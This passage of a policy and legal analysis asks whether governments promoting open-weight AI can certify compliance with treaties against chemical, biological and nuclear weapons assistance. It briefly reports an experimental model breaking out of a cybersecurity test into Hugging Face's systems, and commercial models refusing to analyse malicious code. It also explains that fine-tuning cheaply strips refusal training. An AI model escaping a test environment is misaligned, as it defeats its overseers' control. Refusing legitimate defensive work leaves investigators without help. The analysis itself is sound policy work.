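# Government promotion of open-weight AI and commitments against weapons assistance

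## Open-weight models, weapons assistance and certification

The governments of the United States, China and France encourage companies to publish powerful AI models for anyone to download. All three have also accepted duties not to help others obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Can a government that encourages the release of such models assure other states that it is fulfilling those duties?

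Commitments against weapons assistance have mostly relied on control over physical goods. A state can license the export of a centrifuge, refuse a buyer, and later send inspectors to check where the machine is. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files. Once a company posts them on a public website, copies spread without a full record of who holds them, and the government that welcomed the release has no more control over them than anyone else. That government may still be keeping its commitment, but this will be harder to demonstrate.

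### Weights, and what "open" covers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that runs them. The weights determine the model's output for a given input. A developer sets them by training the model, which means running it over vast amounts of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Training takes enormous computing power, but copying the trained weights only requires downloading them.

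An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can access a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host, and they do not receive the weights.

Many people call open-weight models "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls this imprecise shorthand, since developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. Fully open-source AI would let an outsider study and rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. Exceptions include a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, releasing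 the weights, data and training code together.

Outsiders who have to vouch for a model but have only its weights can't check the training data to confirm a developer's claim to have left out dangerous material. They can test what the finished model can do.

### What changes when the weights are out

The strongest open-weight model now available, Kimi-K3.1-Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, is easy to obtain. Its download page on the public repository Hugging Face has the model files, a licence and a few lines of code for running them.

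From that point the developer cannot take the model back. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese lab, announced that it was phasing out its hosted V4-Pro model and would send all requests for it to a newer one, V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek could withdraw the hosted model by changing its own servers, but anyone who had already downloaded the V4-Pro weights could go on running them and pass them on. Even Hedlin (2026), who argues for more American open models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says that there is no "kill switch".

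The developer also cannot see what people do with a model they download and run on their own machines. Every request to a closed model, by contrast, passes through computers that its developer or a licensed host controls, so the operator can keep logs, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The problem is slightly smaller for very large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most people who want it will rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers. But a careful wrongdoer with money can still run it privately, and smaller models do not need a host. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, works with common programs for running models locally, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

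Releasing a model's weights also gives users control over its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers, run on the developer's servers and are not included with the downloaded weights. Others are tendencies to refuse that were trained into the weights. Users can alter these by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that this takes minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to a harmless task. Developers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove, but their results are still disputed.

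The freedom to alter a model has legitimate uses. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports that the company then did the work with a Chinese open-weight model.

People make derivative models by modifying or further training published weights, and these models can be better than the original at things nobody measured when the original was released. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, much more training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). An examiner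 who tested K3 at its release would have recorded the lower figure. Few outsiders could afford as much training as Moonshot did, but the published weights gave them the same starting point.

Legal rules are hard to apply to models derived from other models. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, found it unclear how the order would apply to fine-tuned versions, or to separate models that other companies had trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Licences give developers only weak control over how their models are used. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

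### Weapons assistance and how to measure it

A weapons-assistance commitment is a state's legal duty or political promise not to help others obtain weapons of mass destruction, and not to let anyone else help them. Recent proposals explicitly cover AI systems. The dangers are usually abbreviated as CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

Much of what a chatbot can say about such weapons is already in encyclopaedias, school textbooks and histories of the Cold War, and repeating it gives a would-be weapon maker almost no help. Assistance becomes a concern when a model does what a book can't, such as working out from a user's description why an attempt failed, putting the stages of a project in order and identifying what is missing, or fitting its advice to a particular person's skills and equipment. An experienced colleague gives this kind of help, and states have long tried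 to stop their own experts from giving it to the wrong people.

The category is wider for models that can act as well as talk. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs code and uses files on its own. The person who downloads published weights chooses whether to use them in a simple question-and-answer tool or a capable agent.

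Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. If 10 in 100 novices can complete a safe stand-in task using internet search alone, and 25 in 100 can when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The figure depends heavily on who the participants are, since an expert may gain nothing where a novice gains a lot, or the reverse.

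*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. A model may therefore give a good deal of uplift but carry little marginal risk if people could already get the same help elsewhere.

Moonshot made a similar argument about hacking, though not about weapons, when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it had removed cyberattack material from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. The published version scored 81% on the company's exploitation test. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, scored 85.7% according to Moonshot, and a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts scored 90.5%. By that one measure, the release did not raise the best score among freely available models, but the uncut version would have. The problem with this argument is that as soon as any developer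 publishes a more capable model, the marginal risk of every later release at that level falls, including releases that a cautious government would have stopped a month before.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, stated in advance, above which a developer is to withhold a model or give it special protection. Pre-release testing examines a model for dangerous abilities before anyone can use it, to determine whether it exceeds the threshold. A developer can often correct for a testing mistake after releasing a closed model, but examiners get only one chance with an open-weight model, and they have to judge what it could become after further training as well as what it does today. Developers also use different thresholds. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

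*Certification* is a government's formal statement to other states that it is keeping a commitment, with supporting evidence. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of commitment, which would require different amounts of proof. A duty of conduct obliges a state to take reasonable measures. A government could show that it had met this duty with records of tests, rules for developers and prosecutions of those who break them, even if something later went wrong. A duty of result obliges a state to ensure that an outcome does or does not occur. To certify that nobody has obtained weapons help from any model its companies have published, a government would need to know what happens on private computers all over the world, which no government knows.

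### Who publishes the leading models

Some open-weight developers are national champions, companies that a government favours with money, contracts, computing power or diplomatic support. Others compete without such support. The leading open-weight developers in early December 2026 are Chinese, French and American.

Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash under the permissive MIT licence and, according to a TechNode headline of 4 December, has set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights. Z.ai makes GLM-5.3. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to Сизов's *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story.

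Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without open weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, and said it had added safety training to reduce CBRN risks. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) links the safety changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B with open weights in early December.

The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The German site KIberblick, in *Mistral Large 4* (2026), says the modified MIT licence makes the model free to use until the user sells hosting of it, and places the model behind the best Chinese open models.

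The newest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. Amazon (2026) reports results on seven coding tests and ranks Ergo first among US open-weight models on all of them. Meta has Muse Spark Open, the chipmaker Nvidia has Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the start-up Thinking Machines launched an open-weight model in July.

People use these models heavily. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The count covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it excludes copies that people run privately.

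### How far behind they are

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how far an open-weight model is behind by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights were released. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

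Estimates of the gap vary by measure. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a different index at its October launch. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the general gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

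Averages also hide how uneven the models are. These scores come from Amazon's comparison, mostly from its own test runs. Higher scores are better, and the last three columns show closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM 5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
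| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal test) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

The best open model has caught up with closed models on ordinary software work. It scores about half as much as the leading closed models on scientific tasks, and less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra on very long tasks. Building a weapon is closer to a long scientific project than to a coding exercise, so the results on scientific and very long tasks are probably the better guide, although none of the four tests measures weapons work. If open models keep trailing closed ones by the margin in Raschka's figures, a government that first sees a worrying general ability in a closed product has a few months before people can download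 something comparable. It may have less warning, since labs can reach a given level in private before the public sees it.

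## What states have promised about weapons assistance

A government's duties during those few months of warning depend on what it has promised. The United States, China and France all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a 2004 Security Council resolution adds duties concerning terrorists and other non-state groups. These texts legally bind all three governments, but none mentions AI. Several newer statements do mention it, but they are political promises, appeals or proposals.

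### The treaties and Resolution 1540

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has separate rules for transferring biological weapons and for helping others to make them. A state may not transfer weapons, agents or equipment "to any recipient whatsoever", including private people. It also undertakes not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" states, groups of states or international organisations to make or acquire them, but this second rule does not mention private people.

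Summaries often omit this difference. UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, describes the ban as covering help to "anyone". The difference matters for AI because a published model looks more like assistance than like the transfer of a weapon, and the people most likely to misuse such a model are individuals and small groups.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory and wherever else it has jurisdiction or control. This duty covers what private individuals do, but only in those places. The convention has no inspectors to check whether states comply.

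The Chemical Weapons Convention went further two decades later. Under Article I, a state may never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. Article VII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, and to back this with criminal penalties. The state must extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad, and must not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control. Since assisting others is one of the forbidden activities, every member state must make it a crime for a company, including an AI developer, to assist a chemical weapon maker.

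The main text on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article I, its five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States, China and France, promise not to help any state without nuclear weapons to get them. As with biological weapons, the assistance clause covers only help to states.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) bars states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council called proliferation a threat to international peace, which allowed it to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and, as a Chatham House briefing explains, to make these rules binding. States must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against such attempts and against anyone who assists or finances them. They must also set up domestic controls over related materials, including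 border and export controls, and report to a committee on what they have done.

A government that knowingly coached a private group in making a biological weapon would breach Resolution 1540, but not the assistance clause of the Biological Weapons Convention, because the group is not a state. If the group worked on the government's own territory, Article IV of the convention would also apply.

It is less clear whether the resolution's export-control rules cover a model's weights. The Council defined "related materials" to include technology that could be used to design or produce these weapons, but only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. Export controls commonly exempt information that is already public, so they are awkward to apply to weights that anyone can download. Supporters of open models can also point to the preamble, where the Council affirmed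 that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation" in technology for peaceful purposes. In the same sentence, the Council warned against using peaceful goals as "a cover for proliferation".

### Promises that name AI

In November 2023 all three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about the risks of advanced AI in fields such as biotechnology but contained no promise about weapons assistance. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 came closer to one. Its signatories, 27 countries and the European Union, recognised that AI could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They cited the two conventions and Resolution 1540 as relevant law, and planned to work with companies on thresholds for such risks. The United States and France signed the statement.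 China took part in the summit but did not sign.

At the same summit, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies included Mistral, Amazon, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. The commitments leave each company to decide which risks are severe and where to set the thresholds.

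In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, scientists, former politicians and organisations urged governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for. The deadline they proposed, the end of 2026, is less than four weeks away. Their examples of possible red lines include deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

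The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in May 2026 and again in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days. After the September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The channel would be useful if one government needed to warn the other that somebody was misusing a published model, but the governments promised only to talk, not to stop any release.

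Britain's proposal is the newest. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Negotiators could choose to include tests for weapons assistance in the independent checks.

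| Promise | Legally binding? | Names help with weapons? | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | No | Yes, chemical and biological | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | No, company pledges | No, companies define the risks | Amazon, Meta and others | Zhipu AI | Mistral |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | No, an appeal to governments | Yes, as a possible red line | No government signature | No government signature | No government signature |
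| US-China incident channel (September 2026) | No | No | Agreed | Agreed | Not involved |
| Manchester Compact (November 2026) | Proposal only | Not among the announced subjects | Not yet negotiated | Not yet negotiated | Not yet negotiated |

The Seoul statement is the only one of these in which governments themselves explicitly mention weapons assistance, and China has not joined it. Another state that wants to hold all three states to a common standard must therefore use the older texts.

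### Whether a company's release is an act of the state

No international court has ruled on the release of an AI model, so lawyers must argue from general rules. The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a UN body of legal experts. Under these articles, a state commits a wrong when its conduct, including an omission, breaches one of its international obligations, even if its own law allowed the conduct. The articles do not set out what those obligations are. The Commission (2001) stressed in its draft commentary that this depends on the treaty or other rule in question.

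Under the articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries and armies, of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A private company that decides to publish a model normally fits none of these descriptions. A government laboratory might, and if a ministry instructed a company to publish a particular model, the release would probably be the state's act too. A state can also become responsible for private conduct by acknowledging and adopting it as its own, but praising a release as a national success would probably not be enough.

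Subsidizing a group does not by itself make a state responsible for everything the group does. In the 1980s the United States funded and supplied the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. When Nicaragua sued, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The International Law Commission concludes from the case that a general situation of dependence and support is not enough to attribute a group's conduct to a state.

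The International Court of Justice took the same position in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (now Serbia), which had supported those forces. Yugoslavia had even paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, but according to the court's own summary, this did not automatically make them organs of the Yugoslav state. To hold Yugoslavia responsible for the killings themselves, Bosnia had to show either that the forces depended on it completely, or that it had given instructions or exercised "effective control" over the particular operations in which the killings took place, but Bosnia could show neither.

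In the Tadić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, which required only "overall control" over an armed group. Even under this test, the state had to help plan and supervise the group's operations, not just finance and equip it. So under either test, state grants, cheap computing power or contracts would not by themselves make a company's release an act of the state.

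A government still has to answer for a grant it makes, because the grant is its own act. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had to answer for the support it gave the contras. A government that funds an open-weight model therefore has to be able to show that its funding was not itself assistance to a weapon maker.

### What "assist" requires

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles is the general rule on assistance. A state that helps another state commit a wrong is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the helping state done it. For human rights abuses, the commentary sets a stricter test of whether the helping state "was aware of and intended to facilitate" them. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule requires intention as well as knowledge. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which works on reparations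 for victims of war, the commentary refers to a state that deliberately takes part in another's wrong. The helping state is responsible only for its own contribution, so it does not necessarily owe the victims compensation for all the harm that followed.

The rule in Article 16 is about states helping other states, not strangers who download a model. As an example of such help, Moynihan (2016) cites countries that opened their airspace or territory to the forces invading Iraq in 2003. A legal analysis at Just Security, a website on law and national security, discusses whether the rule also covers a state's aid to organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice faced a similar difficulty in 2007, because the killers at Srebrenica did not count as a state under Article 16. The court noted that the article was not directly relevant, but used the same idea of assistance to decide what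 complicity in genocide means.

The chemical weapons convention already forbids assisting "anyone", so Article 16 does not need to be extended to cover such assistance. But the convention does not define what a state must know before its conduct counts as assisting. The nearest guide is the Court's reasoning on complicity, which set a high standard by requiring an accomplice to act with "full knowledge of the facts". The judges had little doubt that the killers at Srebrenica had used resources from Belgrade. But they did not find Serbia complicit, because Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the plan to destroy the group when they supplied the aid. The Bosnian Serb leaders had decided to kill only shortly before the killings began.

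By that standard, a government that funds an open-weight model is far from complicit. Like a government that pays for chemistry degrees, it knows that some of the people who benefit will have bad intentions, but it doesn't know who they are or what they plan.

The treaty drafters' phrase "in any way" and the Security Council's "any form of support" describe the kind of help a state gives, and they don't address what the state knows. It is also possible to read them more broadly, on the view that the drafters and the Council chose these words to leave no loopholes, so that a government assists whenever its money ends up helping, whatever it knew.

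 If knowledge did not matter, every state that publishes chemical research would be at risk of breaching the convention, and no state accepts that.

However, a government can't protect itself by choosing not to find out, because many lawyers treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. Moynihan also asks whether a state must check in advance how its help will be used. When a government sends arms to an ally, it can look at the ally's record and ask for assurances. An open release has no particular recipient to check, so the government can examine only the model.

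### Conduct or result

The Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, but was neither responsible for the genocide nor complicit in it. The finding on prevention is the most useful part of the judgment for open-weight models.

The International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide is one of conduct, which requires a state to use "all means reasonably available" to it. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned, which depends partly on its distance from events and its political ties. The duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it, so it requires much less knowledge than complicity does. Belgrade had unusual influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and had received warnings, but it could not show that it had done anything to prevent the genocide.

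The judges added that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed anyway, because several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. If this reasoning carries over to weapons, it weakens a common defence of open releases, which is that people can already get the same help from a rival's model. Low marginal risk could still affect which precautions were reasonable, but it would not excuse a government for taking none.

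The Court also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide actually takes place. This is odd for a duty of conduct, because a state that makes no effort has failed in such a duty whether or not disaster follows. On the Court's approach, a government could allow the release of a dangerous model without scrutiny and stay within the law as long as nobody misused it.

The judges said they were interpreting only the Genocide Convention, not every treaty with a duty to prevent something. The weapons texts have to be read on their own terms, and they contain different kinds of duty. A government can always comply with a ban on assisting by not assisting, so having done its best does not excuse a breach. The duty to pass criminal laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention is one of result, and compliance is easy to check because it depends on whether the laws exist. Resolution 1540 also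 requires states to enforce their laws, so passing a statute is not enough.

The duty to "prohibit and prevent" under the Biological Weapons Convention is harder to classify. It is more convincingly read as a duty to make every reasonable effort, although "any necessary measures" could mean whatever it takes to succeed. Lawyers usually read duties of prevention as duties of effort, and no government can guarantee what happens in every private laboratory on its territory.

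The obligation is still demanding for a government that promotes open-weight models, because nearly all of the government's influence comes before publication, when it can pay for tests, make funding depend on the results, or ask the company to wait. After publication, it could not easily excuse itself by arguing that the weights are impossible to recall. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state can be excused when events beyond its control make it impossible to meet an obligation, but not if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

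### A funded model and a stranger abroad

Suppose a government gives a company a grant and time on a public supercomputer to train a model. The company tests the model, finds that it gives novices little help with chemical weapons, and publishes the weights. A year later, a foreigner in another country removes the safety training and uses the model to help make a nerve agent.

The release is the company's act, and the grant does not change that. The government also did not assist the foreigner in the sense the Court used for complicity, because it knew nothing of the plan. The remaining question is whether the government breached its duty to prevent.

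If that duty is a duty of conduct, the government's case depends on what it did before publication. The case would be stronger if the testers had also tried the model with its safeguards removed, since these were well known to be easy to remove, and if the government had been prepared to withhold its support after a bad result. A government that could show both would have kept its commitment even though somebody made a weapon. The country where the foreigner lives has the first responsibility for stopping them.

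If the duty is one of result, good tests are no defence, because the government had to ensure that nobody on its territory assisted a chemical weapon maker, and a company there published something that helped one. But if assisting requires knowledge, the company did not assist the foreign weapon maker, and the government has met its duty. Certification is therefore impossible only if the duty is one of result and a company can assist someone without knowing it.

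The answer would be different if the testers had reported that the model gave novices serious help and the ministry had urged the company to publish it anyway. A charge of complicity would probably still fail, because the ministry would not have known about this particular foreigner. But it would have known of a serious danger and had the means to reduce it. If a court applied the reasoning of the Bosnia judgment to the weapons conventions, the government would be in much the same position as Serbia, which the International Court of Justice found had failed to prevent genocide but was not complicit in it. Skipping the tests would not help the government much, since a government that funds a powerful model should normally know that the danger needs checking.

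## The United States: open models as a national priority

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, made the spread of open-weight models an aim of national policy. It also assigned federal agencies to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, including help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The plan does not make promotion depend on testing. A company can publish a model that no agency has tested, and a bad test result does not oblige anyone to withhold a model.

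### The case for promotion

In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, the administration says start-ups can use open models "without being dependent on a closed model provider". Many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company, and academic researchers often need a model's weights for rigorous experiments. If enough of these users build on the same open models, those models could become global standards. The administration therefore sees "geostrategic value" in them and wants them to be American and "founded on American values".

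Its practical proposals were modest. Officials were to make it easier for start-ups and academics to rent large amounts of computing power, give researchers more access to private companies' models and data, and encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The decision whether to publish a model stayed "fundamentally up to the developer". That position is safe for the government under the law of state responsibility, because a company that decides for itself is not acting on the state's instructions.

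According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. A later section of the plan reflects some of the same concern. It calls for strong export controls on sensitive technologies, but publishing a model makes it available in every country at once.

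A year later, more than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter that made a fuller case for open models. Microsoft (2026) published the letter, dated 24 July 2026, as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, joined within days, but Anthropic did not.

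The signatories' economic argument is that open models increase competition. When many organisations can adapt and run an advanced model, developers compete more, as do the companies that sell computing power and applications, so prices fall. Customers are less likely to get stuck with one provider. They can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for the most capable one only when a problem needs it.

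The signatories also believe that openness makes AI safer. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities". Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese open-weight model after its break-in supports this argument. Outsiders can also study an open model and repair its weaknesses, whereas closed models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can do great damage.

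The signatories acknowledge the main drawback, which is that a developer gives up control of a model by publishing its weights, and nobody can easily track or undo the changes that other people make to it. They still oppose a prohibition and would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". For biological weapons, a lot depends on what counts as a demonstration. A controlled trial in which a model helped novices with a safe stand-in task could be enough. If they mean an actual attack, the protection would come too late, because nobody could recall the weights.

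The letter does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and its argument about defenders applies less well to them than to hacking. A programmer who uses a model to find a software flaw can often fix it within days and send the fix to everyone, but a scientist who designs a vaccine with one still has to test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people.

Hedlin defends promotion on safety grounds. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, and people will keep downloading them, so the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or else cede the global ecosystem to China. This argument is persuasive for ordinary businesses, which could well switch to an American model that was as good and as cheap. But a would-be weapon maker will choose whichever model helps most and refuses least, and the other models will still be online after a safer American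 one is released.

### Why supporters see no conflict with the weapons treaties

The Action Plan covers weapons separately from open models. In the section on national security, the administration accepts that frontier AI could soon create new dangers, including by helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wants the government to evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers. It reasons that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have.

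The section on biosecurity covers physical supplies, specifically the custom DNA that laboratories order from specialist companies. A person trying to build a dangerous virus might order it too, so careful suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The administration proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that do this, and enforcing the requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises. It also wanted suppliers to share data so that a suspicious customer refused by one could not simply buy from another.

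American criminal law takes a similar approach. Knowingly helping someone make a chemical weapon is a federal crime. Under a 1999 law, distributing instructions for a weapon of mass destruction is a crime only if the distributor intends the instructions to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use them for one. A company that publishes a general-purpose model worldwide has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

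A supporter of open models can argue that the United States keeps its commitments against weapons assistance by punishing people who misuse models and guarding the materials they would need. On this view, a model, like a chemistry degree, is dangerous only when combined with other things that the state can control. The argument also applies whichever model a weapon maker uses, including a Chinese one.

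The plan leaves large gaps. The proposed rule on DNA orders would bind universities and institutes with federal grants, which are the customers least likely to be planning an attack. A private buyer could still look for a supplier that does not screen. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons, or about a pathogen that someone takes from nature or steals from a laboratory. The plan also attaches no consequences to the evaluations.

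In the Bosnia case, a state's duty to prevent began when it learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The United States published its concern about AI and biological weapons in the plan, so it would find it hard to argue later that it was unaware of the possibility.

### Export rules and published weights

American officials had already considered restrictions under President Biden. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, found that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting models with widely available weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence, particularly on marginal risk, and to prepare to act if it changed.

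The Commerce Department's export regulations already generally exempted unclassified technology and software that the owner had made public without restricting its further distribution. Scientists and open-source programmers rely on this exemption, because without it they might need a licence to put a paper or program online.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each advance in open models would have freed some closed models from control. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

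The exemption for published material has exceptions. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has controlled certain computer files for making guns, even if they are posted online, when they are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. Officials could in principle write a similar exception for the weights of models above a capability threshold, but it would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules on encryption software, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided it. Weights are less like speech than source code is, because people can't read them, but they also have more uses than a gun file, which has only one.

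### An executive order about hacking

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

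Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company could ask the government whether its model was covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. This sequence suits closed models, which a company can offer to a few customers first and to more later. A company that publishes weights can't stage its release this way unless it first runs the model as a closed service.

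The president ruled out compulsion, so nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models or mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its section on criminals covers only computer crime and instructs the Attorney General to prioritise cases of hacking and related fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

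### The directive on two closed models

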